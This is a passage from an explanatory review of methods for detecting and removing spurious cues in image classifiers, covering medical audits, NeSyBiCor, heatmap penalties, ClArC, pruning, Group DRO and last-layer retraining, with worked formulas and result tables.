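The clearest spurious cue in this series of papers appeared in 2022, before any clinician was involved. Ngan and colleagues wanted to know whether concepts found in one disease could help explain a classifier for another. They averaged each filter's ten strongest feature maps, sorted the averages into clusters, and named four of the clusters after parts of the chest. About two thirds of the filters in their effusion networks fell into a fifth cluster with no clear region. They then applied the same clusters to networks that detect COVID-19. This carried over a vocabulary for describing filters, but the study did not test whether a network trained on one disease can diagnose the other.

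The COVID-19 rules were 98.6% accurate, with a fidelity of 99.7%. But one began with a filter called MC, which belonged to the cluster without a region. The group plotted the filter's responses and looked at the images that produced the highest and lowest values. Responses were high for sharp X-rays with a black background and low for greyish ones, and the network had learned to associate sharpness with health. The healthy images came from CheXpert and the COVID-19 images from another collection, the same arrangement that produced shortcuts in the networks DeGrave and colleagues audited.

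This is a success for reading rules, since a heatmap would probably have missed a cue that covers the whole image. However, the group had already noted that pooling two collections could introduce differences in image quality, so they knew what to look for. They recommended correcting the network but did not report doing so. Deleting MC might not have been enough, because switching off its entire cluster hardly changed the network's accuracy, and other filters in the rules seemed to detect "haziness" in the lungs, which may be hard to distinguish from a grey picture.

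In the later effusion study, nobody established what PA responds to. It could be a cue of the same kind, or a sign of disease that the reviewer did not recognise. The collarbone filters are also unexplained, though the group suggests that they may indicate how the patient was positioned for the X-ray. Very ill patients often cannot stand, so position could have been a shortcut. Comparing the filters' responses to standing and lying patients would have tested this.

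### Dermatologists and generated images

Doctors can also audit a classifier without seeing its filters. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues did this with five skin cancer classifiers, two of them smartphone apps for the public, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, a 2023 preprint. For each classifier, the researchers trained networks that redraw a photograph of a skin lesion in two versions, one that the classifier classifies as benign and one that it classifies as malignant. Any difference between the two versions may be a feature the classifier uses.

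The redrawing network's pictures must look real, produce the intended answer from the classifier, and allow the original photograph to be recovered. An earlier version of the method also changed features that were only correlated with the answer. To test their improved version, the researchers trained a classifier on images without added marks, then put a red dot on every melanoma in the redrawing network's own training set. Because the classifier had never seen the dot, it was unlikely to depend on it. The old method still altered the dot, but the new one did not.

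Two dermatologists who co-wrote the study then compared the pairs without knowing which classifier a pair belonged to or which version was the malignant one. They described the differences in the first 100 pairs in their own words, and the team turned these descriptions into a list for the remaining pairs. The 192 photographs and five classifiers produced 960 pairs. At half an hour for 20 pairs, that is about 24 hours of work for each dermatologist.

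All five classifiers relied on how dark the lesion was, and most treated darker lesions as more suspicious, as dermatologists do. Several also responded to the number of colours in the lesion or to irregular pigment patterns. But the dermatologists also found many differences outside the lesion, including hair, skin texture and a pink tint over the whole picture. The tint shifted one classifier's output toward benign and another's toward malignant.

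The researchers could confirm the effect of the tint because colour is easy to change without changing anything else. When they shifted the colour of 20,260 photographs and ran the classifiers again, the outputs changed in the directions the dermatologists' observations predicted. The largest average change was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other cues are harder to edit one at a time, so the evidence for them comes from the generated pairs.

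In the photographs taken with ordinary cameras, the malignant version consistently had darker surrounding skin. The classifier could be responding to skin colour, lighting or both, and the generated pictures cannot show which.

To measure agreement, the researchers asked each dermatologist which picture in a pair looked more like a melanoma, and compared the answers with the classifier's using Cohen's kappa:

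$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If a dermatologist and a classifier agree on 80 of 100 pairs and chance would give 50, kappa is 0.6. If they agree on only 40, it is −0.2. Kappa was negative for the classifier ModelDerm on pictures taken through a dermatoscope (a magnifying instrument for skin), which its training set did not include. The smartphone app Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists, but other classifiers were more accurate. These values measure agreement between dermatologists and classifiers, not how often the two dermatologists noticed the same differences.

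The audit is stronger evidence than the effusion study that experts can find cues nobody had suspected, because the dermatologists could write down anything they saw and the colour test confirmed one of their findings. But training one redrawing network took between a week and a month, and the result is a list of influences that doesn't explain how they combine into a decision, whereas rules do describe combinations, at least of filters.

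### Missing comparisons

None of these studies had a control group. For the effusion rules, a second doctor could have reviewed the same tree independently to show whether two experts reject the same filters. The study could also have compared the doctor with a program that picks filters by region alone. If the program did as well, medical judgement added little beyond the list of regions. The group argues that its rules explain more than heatmaps, which highlighted the middle of the chest in all of its examples, but it did not ask doctors to use both. It also did not measure clinicians' trust, although increasing it was a stated aim. In the skin study, people without medical training could have looked at the same pairs. They would probably have noticed a pink tint, but might not have known that hair is irrelevant to melanoma.

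Nobody tested the edited effusion rules or their student models at another hospital. Ngan and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that tests on new kinds of data were still to come. The images used to train their region finder came from a different hospital, the NIH Clinical Center, and are labeled for effusion, so they could have been used for a first test. Without one, we can't tell whether removing the collarbone filters made the classifier more reliable, which was the reason for removing them. DeGrave and colleagues did test their five classifiers on photographs from clinics that had supplied none of the training data, and all five did poorly. But they did not repair any of the classifiers, so their study doesn't show whether acting on an expert's findings improves a classifier.

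### Deleting a cue that has no name

A doctor who removes every filter without a clinical meaning may remove a sound one. Networks can, for example, recognise a patient's sex from the retina using signs that eye specialists do not know. DeGrave (2024) points out in his dissertation, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, that such unexpected behaviour could lead to new ways of detecting disease. Such behaviour may be common. An abstract in Stanford's *All Publications* describes DREAM, a method for finding the signals behind such predictions. The signals it identified accounted for about 15% of performance in radiology and 42% in dermatology.

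Ngan and colleagues take the opposite view on clinical use. They consider it contrary to good medical practice to rely on filters that nobody can interpret, but they want to record these filters and review them as medical knowledge grows. A review article, *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?*, gives a reason for such caution: a diagnosis may rest on a feature that only happens to accompany the disease, and nobody can verify this. A doctor who knows that a classifier looks for a blurred heart border can check the border and disregard the answer if something other than the disease has blurred it, but PA gives the doctor no such feature to check.

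Medicine does not always require an explanation, however. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it worked. An unnamed filter could be justified in the same way if it kept predicting the disease at hospitals with other scanners and patients. The effusion filters have no such record, since all the evidence for them comes from a few hundred images in one collection. That is a good reason to leave PA out for now, but it applies equally to the hilum filters that replaced it, which had a name and a plausible explanation but had not been tested any further.

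## Retraining experiments: removing a cue from a network

The doctor in Ngan and colleagues' study changed a rule-set but not the network it came from. In 2024, Padalkar and colleagues proposed a way to make such corrections to the network itself. Their method, NeSyBiCor (for "neurosymbolic bias correction"), starts from the rules that NeSyFOLD extracts. For each class, a person lists the concepts the network should use and those it should avoid. Further training then pushes the filters towards the concepts on the first list and away from those on the second.

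### From a list of concepts to a penalty

For bedrooms, Padalkar and colleagues chose "bed" as a desired concept and "wall" and "floor" as undesired ones. For kitchens, they chose work surfaces, ranges and sinks as desired concepts and walls and cabinets as undesired ones.

The method first turns each concept into a list of numbers, because training cannot use a word such as "sky". It selects the filters that have the concept in their name and count in favour of the class in the rules. For each filter, it finds the ten training images with the strongest response, writes out their feature maps as lists, and averages them. It then averages the results across the filters to get the concept's vector. In VGG16, a feature map from the last convolutional layer is 14 by 14, so the vector has 196 numbers.

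The new part of the loss compares every filter's feature map with these vectors, for every training image:

$$L_{SS}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\Big[\lambda_B\sum_{b\in B}\cos(r_j^i,r_b)-\lambda_G\sum_{g\in G}\cos(r_j^i,r_g)\Big]$$

Here $r_j^i$ is the feature map of filter $j$ for image $i$, $B$ is the set of undesired concepts, $G$ is the set of desired ones, and $r_b$ and $r_g$ are the vectors for concepts in those sets. Padalkar and Gupta also used cosine similarity to group filters. Training minimises the sum of this loss and the ordinary classification loss. The weights were 0.05 for $\lambda_B$ and 0.001 for $\lambda_G$, so the loss weights dissimilarity to undesired concepts 50 times as heavily as similarity to desired ones.

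For example, suppose each map has only four positions, two at the top of the picture and two at the bottom, and the vector for "sky" is (3, 3, 0, 0). A filter with the map (5, 5, 0, 0) has a cosine of 1 with this vector and adds 0.05 to the loss. A filter with the map (0, 0, 4, 4), which responds only at the bottom, has a cosine of 0 and adds nothing.

This example also shows a weakness, because the vector records only where the sky filters respond. A filter that detects mountain tops and has the map (2, 2, 0, 0) gets the same penalty as a sky filter. A sky filter can also lower its penalty without losing its response to the sky. If its map changes from (5, 5, 0, 0) to (5, 5, 5, 5), the cosine falls to 0.71, although the response at the top is as strong as before.

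The formula also applies to all images alike, although the lists differ between classes. For example, trees are desired for forest roads but undesired for streets. If training followed the formula as printed, the stronger weight would push filters away from trees even in pictures of forest roads.

### Desert roads without the sky

One of the six tasks was to tell desert roads from streets. The original rules could classify an image as a desert road when a filter called "sky1" was active. A network could learn this association because photographs of desert roads show a lot of open sky, while buildings hide much of the sky in photographs of streets. Padalkar and colleagues listed sky and buildings as undesired for desert roads, and ground, sand and desert as desired.

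Two filters, sky1 and sky2, counted in favour of "desert road". The method averaged their maps into a vector for "sky" and retrained the network for five passes through the images. By then, some filters may have learned to detect a kind of sky that the vector did not represent, such as dense cloud. The method therefore ran NeSyFOLD again on the partly retrained network, computed new vectors from the filters in the new rules, and averaged them with the old ones. It repeated this every five passes, for a total of 50 passes.

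After retraining, none of the rules involved the sky. The only filter that counted in favour of "desert road" was "ground1_road1". Padalkar and colleagues thought "sand" would describe it better than "ground", but that name was not possible with the labelled photographs. The rule-set shrank from ten conditions to four and was still right on 97% of the test images.

A concept gets a vector only if a filter in the current rules is named after it. Listing "sand" as desired, for example, has no effect if no rule mentions sand. NeSyBiCor can therefore strengthen concepts already in the rules but cannot introduce new ones.

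### Results on six tasks

Padalkar and colleagues measured success by counting the training images that the rules classified using an undesired concept. The table gives the figures before and after retraining. Accuracy and fidelity were measured on test images, and size is the number of conditions in the rules.

| Task | Undesired concept used | Desired concept used | Rules' accuracy | Fidelity | Size |
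|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 66% → 47% | 33% → 53% | 86% → 78% | 87% → 74% | 41 → 11 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 36% → 1% | 57% → 99% | 91% → 93% | 93% → 86% | 23 → 9 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 67% → 29% | 30% → 57% | 79% → 74% | 82% → 78% | 51 → 24 |
| Bathroom, bedroom | 11% → 0% | 82% → 60% | 92% → 93% | 92% → 88% | 23 → 6 |
| Desert road, street | 46% → 0% | 47% → 95% | 97% → 97% | 97% → 96% | 10 → 4 |
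| Desert road, highway | 46% → 36% | 47% → 29% | 86% → 86% | 91% → 77% | 27 → 6 |
| Average | 45% → 19% | 49% → 66% | 89% → 87% | 90% → 83% | 29 → 10 |

Undesired concepts became less common in every task after retraining. The rise in desired concepts is harder to interpret, because an image counted as "desired" only if no undesired concept was involved. Suppose a rule for bedrooms requires both a bed, which is desired, and a floor, which is not. If retraining removes the floor from the rule, an image classified by that rule moves from "undesired" to "desired", even though the rule already included the bed.

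In two tasks, the share of images covered by rules with desired concepts also fell, from 82% to 60% for bathrooms and bedrooms and from 47% to 29% for desert roads and highways. The share covered by rules with concepts on neither list rose from 7% to 40% in the first task and from 7% to 35% in the second. Padalkar and colleagues describe the person as indifferent to these concepts, but nobody had judged them, so they could include new spurious cues.

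Accuracy fell most in the task with kitchens, from 86% to 78%. Cabinets were undesired there, although they are a fairly good sign of a kitchen. The paper warns that banning an essential concept, such as beds in bedrooms, can hurt accuracy.

### Whether the cue left the network

Padalkar and colleagues used NeSyFOLD both to identify the filters that defined each undesired concept and to produce the rules for checking whether the concept was gone. A cue that moved to a part of the network that NeSyFOLD does not examine would therefore count as removed.

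That could happen if the cue spread over many filters. For example, one filter's response might rise by 20 whenever there is sky in the picture, and the later layers might add this to the score for "desert road". After retraining, twenty filters might each rise by 1 instead, which the later layers could still add up to 20. But each filter also varies by more than 1 for other reasons, so none of them would separate the classes well after binarisation, and the rule-learning algorithm would be unlikely to choose any of them. The rules would then no longer include the sky, even though the network relied on it as much as before.

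The fall in fidelity is consistent with this possibility but does not prove it. For the three kinds of room, the rules and the network classified 13% of the test images differently before retraining and 26% afterwards. Fidelity stayed at 96% for the desert roads and streets, the best case for the method, but high fidelity does not guarantee that the rules identify the right cue.

The table gives the accuracy of the rules, and the main results don't include the accuracy of the networks. The paper compares the rules only before and after retraining, with no control network trained for another 50 passes without the penalty or with a random list of concepts. Some of the reduction in size may therefore not be due to the lists. Elite BackProp, which uses no lists, also made rules much shorter.

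The most serious gap is that Padalkar and colleagues did not test whether their retrained networks work better on images from other sources, which was the purpose of the method. They suggest that a loss of accuracy on the current data could mean a gain on other data, but all their test images came from the same collection as the training images, where open sky is still a good sign of a desert road. A direct test would use images of desert roads with little visible sky and streets with a lot of it. Covering or replacing the sky in ordinary test images would also show whether the retrained network still responds to it.

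### Penalising heatmaps

An older kind of repair works on heatmaps. Ross and colleagues proposed it in 2017 under the name "right for the right reasons". A person marks the region of a training image that should matter, and training penalises heat everywhere else. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, write a general version of this penalty as

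$$L_{\text{loc}}=\sum_{h,w}(1-M_{hw})\,\hat A_{hw}^2$$

where $M_{hw}$ is 1 inside the marked region and 0 outside, and $\hat A_{hw}$ is the heat at that position, scaled so that the largest value is 1. If two positions inside the region have heat of 1.0 and 0.5 and two outside have 0.8 and 0.1, the penalty is 0.64 + 0.01 = 0.65. Rao and colleagues also tried rewarding the share of the heat that falls inside the region, which is 1.5/2.4, or about 63%, in this example.

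Rao and colleagues tested the idea on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird in the training images is on water and every landbird is on land. The images and labels alone cannot determine whether the bird or the background is the core cue, but a box drawn around the bird can. With boxes on only 1% of the training images, rewarding heat inside the box raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 43.4% to 56.1%. When the researchers reversed the task, so that the network had to classify the background, rewarding heat outside the box raised worst-group accuracy from 56.6% to 62.8%. The boxes shifted the network toward whichever cue the researchers chose, but the effect was limited, since 56.1% is little better than guessing between two classes.

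A network's heatmap can also improve much more than its behaviour. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and planted one of three cues: a coloured square in the corner, a matching type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. They trained networks with several kinds of guidance and tested them on images in which the cue no longer predicted the label. Penalties on heatmaps raised the share of heat on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy by at most 1.6 points.

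One reason may be that a gradient measures only the effect of a small change. Suppose a network's score rises steeply as a tag goes from invisible to faint, then levels off. The gradient is close to zero when the tag is fully visible, so the heatmap doesn't highlight the tag, even though removing it would change the score greatly.

Dembinsky and colleagues had more success when they used the marked regions to make copies of the images that showed only the clothing, and trained the network on these copies as well. This raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. It worked best for the coloured square and for strongly matching backgrounds, which masking removes completely, and less well for the colour cast, which also covers the clothing. All these gains are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on images without the planted correlation.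 A developer who did not know what the shortcut was would not have such images.

NeSyBiCor may have the same problem, because it optimises filters according to rules and then measures success by those rules, just as a heatmap penalty optimises the heatmap. Dembinsky and colleagues tested directly what each of their networks could still use by showing it images with only the cue or only the clothing.

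### Removing a direction

The ClArC ("class artifact compensation") methods look for a cue in the combined responses of many filters, so the cue does not need a filter of its own. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes and compares several of them. All start with images of one class, some with the cue and some without. They calculate a direction $v$ for the cue from the difference between the two groups' responses in one layer, much as TCAV does for a concept. The images come from a single class because otherwise the direction would also capture differences between classes.

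Projective ClArC, or P-ClArC, then gives every image the same amount of the cue. It inserts a step after the chosen layer that changes the responses $a$ to

$$a'=a-(v\cdot a)\,v+(v\cdot z)\,v$$

where $z$ is the average response to images without the cue and $v$ has length 1. In a layer with two filters, let $v$ be (0.6, 0.8) and let an image with a hospital tag give the responses (5, 5). Its amount of the cue is 3 + 4 = 7. If the average for untagged images is 2, the method subtracts 5 times $v$ and passes on (2, 1), which also has an amount of 2. The later layers can no longer use this direction to tell tagged images from untagged ones.

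The method damages the core cue if the two directions overlap. It also removes the cue for every class, which is a problem for a concept such as trees, a poor reason to call something a street but a good one to call it a forest road. A later version, RR-ClArC, can treat classes differently. It leaves the responses alone and retrains the network with a penalty on how much a small change along $v$ would alter the class scores:

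$$L_{RR}=\big(\nabla_a\,[m\cdot f(a)]\cdot v\big)^2$$

Here $f(a)$ is the list of class scores, and $m$ holds a weight for each class. Setting the weight for "forest road" to zero would let the network keep using trees to recognize that class. Because this penalty uses a gradient, it may miss large changes for the same reason that heatmap penalties do.

### Pruning what clean images do not use

These repairs all require someone to have noticed the cue. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, consider a user who receives a network from another organisation without its training data, and has only a small set of images that happen not to contain the cue. On these images, the predictions are right and the heatmaps highlight the right objects, so there seems to be nothing to repair.

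Their method weakens everything that the user's images do not activate. It multiplies the response $a_i$ of each filter by

$$c_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]+\lambda}$$

where the average is over the user's images. With $\lambda=1$, a filter that detects horses and has an average squared response of 9 keeps 90% of its strength. A filter that detects a copyright tag and has an average of 0.01, because there are no tags in these images, keeps about 1%. A second version does the same for directions across filters, which helps when one filter responds to both horses and tags.

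Linhardt and colleagues tested this by adding the cue to every test image. On handwritten digits with a small mark in the corner, the original network lost about 30% of its accuracy, and every repair they tried recovered nearly all of it. On skin photographs with coloured patches, only the version that prunes directions raised accuracy on marked images by more than ten percentage points. Ordinary retraining on clean images made almost no difference there, so leaving the cue out of the new training data was not enough to stop the network from using it.

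Pruning can only reduce what the network responds to, so unlike retraining, it cannot teach the network a new shortcut. But it also weakens useful features that are rare in the user's images, and it does not protect against a cue that those images contain. For example, if a user's bedroom pictures had the same lighting quirk as the original training set, pruning would keep the filters that respond to it. On one ImageNet task, distinguishing mountain bikes from tandems, no repair improved accuracy on marked images.

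### Training for the worst group

Researchers can also reduce shortcuts without explaining the network at all. In the paper that introduced Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues proposed Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x,y;\theta)\mid \text{group }g\big]$$

If waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the images and have a loss of 2.0, while all other birds have a loss of 0.1, the average loss is only 0.12 and the worst-group loss is 2.0. Minimizing the average would therefore change the network little. In practice, training uses all the groups at every step but gives more weight to those with high past losses.

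A large network could satisfy this objective by memorising the few waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues therefore penalised large weights strongly or stopped training early. They also gave small groups priority by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group, where $n_g$ is its number of images. With $C=1$, this adds 0.13 to the loss of a group of 56 images and 0.02 to that of a group of 3,500.

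The gains are large when there are thousands of training images. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) lists worst-group accuracies from earlier work of 86.5% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA for Group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues had reached at most 60.0% and 41.1% with ordinary training. CPT, a 2024 method that also uses group labels, reached 93.5% and 92.0%.

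Group DRO needs to know both the class and the background of every training image. Just Train Twice, another method in the same comparison, does not. It trains one network, then trains a second with extra weight on the images that the first got wrong. Its worst-group accuracies were 86.7% and 81.1%. However, the comparison still needed group labels for the validation images, because it selected each model by its worst-group accuracy on them.

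### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues proposed a simpler repair, deep feature reweighting, which freezes every layer except the last and retrains that layer on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. According to Delzer and Bender, a dataset a quarter the size of the original training data was enough to match methods such as Group DRO.

It works if the earlier layers have already learned the core cue and the final layer merely gives it too little weight. Suppose the frozen layers supply two numbers for each image, $s$ for the bird's shape and $b$ for the background, each +1 for "waterbird" and −1 for "landbird". A shortcut classifier might calculate

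$$\text{score}=1\cdot s+3\cdot b$$

A waterbird in a forest then gets a score of 1 − 3 = −2 and the wrong label. In the balanced set, $b$ is +1 for half of each class, so it no longer helps predict the label. Training lowers its weight towards zero and raises the weight on $s$ without changing any filter, and the same bird now gets a positive score.

The success of this method suggests that a network that classifies by background may still have a good detector for bills or webbed feet. This fits the finding by LaBonte and Muthukumar that a core cue can catch up when enough exceptions remain in the training data. If training had suppressed the core cue entirely, as gradient starvation predicts in its extreme form, there would have been no core features to reweight.

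Retraining the final layer does not change the filters that NeSyFOLD uses, so its table of ones and zeros stays the same. If NeSyFOLD learned its rules from the true labels, it would produce the same rules before and after the repair, even if worst-group accuracy had risen by 30 points. Only rules based on the network's predictions, as ERIC's are, could reflect the change. Also, a rule that includes the sky does not mean that the network lacks a usable detector for sand.

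### When there are only a few exceptions

Delzer and Bender compared several repairs under much harder conditions, which they consider typical of medicine. Most of their training sets had 800 images. In the symmetric versions, the cue matched the label in 98% of those images, so each class had eight exceptions for training and two for validation. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the symmetric versions on large test sets, for a naturally biased set of microscope images of ovarian follicles, and as an average over all nine datasets.

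| Task and planted or natural cue | No repair | Last layer | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; brightness of the background | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 37.3% | 53.6% | 88.3% |
| Smiling; strength of a watermark | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair; gender | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| Cancer in tissue; colour cast from the hospital | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
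| Growth stage of a follicle; its size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Average of all nine datasets | 22.3% | 35.8% | 48.4% | 47.9% | 60.5% | 63.4% |

(The follicle test set is small, which probably explains why four methods have the same score.)

CFKD, for "counterfactual knowledge distillation", alters each image until the network classifies it differently. A teacher then judges whether the class has really changed. If the network classifies the altered picture as "smiling" but only the watermark has become stronger, the picture goes into the training set with the label "not smiling". This creates exceptions to the correlation, so the method can work even if the original data contain none. In the study, however, the teacher was another network, trained on a balanced version of the data, so CFKD used information that the other methods lacked. A human teacher would have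 had to judge about 4,000 pictures for each of the 1,000-image datasets. Bender also helped develop CFKD, so an independent comparison would be useful.

Two of the competing methods were at a disadvantage. Last-layer retraining should use new images, but Delzer and Bender reused training images so that all methods had the same data. The network already classified nearly all of these correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the final layer hardly changed. With 93 images per group, as in the follicle data, last-layer retraining had the best worst-group accuracy of all the methods. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it was used to correct one that was already biased.

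The comparison therefore supports explanation-based repairs mainly where exceptions are very scarce. The repairs also depend heavily on knowing which images contain the cue. Delzer and Bender repeated the tests with labels obtained by clustering heatmaps with SpRAy. They could not get usable labels for four of the nine datasets, including both with gender as the cue. On the other version of the cancer data, worst-group accuracy with Group DRO fell from 75.6% with correct labels to 38.6% with SpRAy's labels, below the unrepaired network's 42.1%.

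### When one shortcut replaces another

Removing a cue does not guarantee that the network will use the core cue instead. Suppose the cow and camel photographs had a third cue, such as an ear tag that indicates the correct label in 92% of images. The tag's log-odds would be 2.44, compared with 2.20 for the shape and 2.94 for the background. When shape and background agree, their combined log-odds of 5.14 outweigh the tag's, so the tag determines the answer only in the 14% of images where they conflict.

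Once the background is removed completely, the best classifier for the remaining cues follows the tag alone, because the tag outweighs the shape in every image. Removing one shortcut therefore raises the share of images decided by the other shortcut, the tag, from 14% to 100%.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues observed this in trained networks and in 2023 called it a "Whac-A-Mole" dilemma. They built a dataset of cars with two spurious cues, the background and an object beside the car. Methods that had labels for only one cue reduced the networks' reliance on it but increased their reliance on the other.

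NeSyBiCor has some protection against this because it extracts new rules every five passes. If retraining replaces clear sky with clouds, the new filters change the vector for "sky". But this works only if the replacement appears in the rules under a name on the list. In the two tasks where desired concepts declined, more than a third of the images ended up with rules whose concepts were on neither list. A replacement shortcut would show up among those concepts, and an expert could look for one in a second round of review.

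Worst-group accuracy can also fail to reveal a replacement cue if the groups are defined only by the first cue. A cow classifier tested on equal numbers of grass and sand pictures could score well on all four combinations of label and background by using ear tags.

### What each repair demands

The repairs differ most in what someone has to provide before training begins.

| Repair | What people must provide | When it is likely to fail |
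|---|---|---|
| NeSyBiCor | Desired and undesired concepts for each class, and outlined objects for naming the filters | The cue has no filter in the rules, or shares its position with a core cue |
| Heatmap penalty | Marked regions in some training images | The cue lies on the object or covers the whole image |
| ClArC | Images of one class labelled by whether they contain the cue | The directions of the cue and the core cue overlap |
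| Pruning | Clean images, ideally hundreds per class | The clean images contain the cue, or lack useful features |
| Group DRO | Class and cue labels for all training and validation images | There are very few exceptions |
| Last-layer retraining | A balanced set with class and cue labels, preferably of new images | The network never learned the core cue |
| CFKD | A program that can redraw the images, and someone to judge thousands of results | There are many classes, or the redrawn images are poor |

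An expert who objects to a rule can use it just to identify the cue, then correct the network by retraining it on newly labelled data. For example, someone who finds "sky, therefore desert road" in a rule-set could label a few hundred new photographs by how much sky they show, retrain the final layer on a balanced selection, and measure accuracy on desert roads with little sky. Padalkar and colleagues compared NeSyBiCor only with the network before retraining, so it is unclear whether changing the filters has any advantage over this simpler method.
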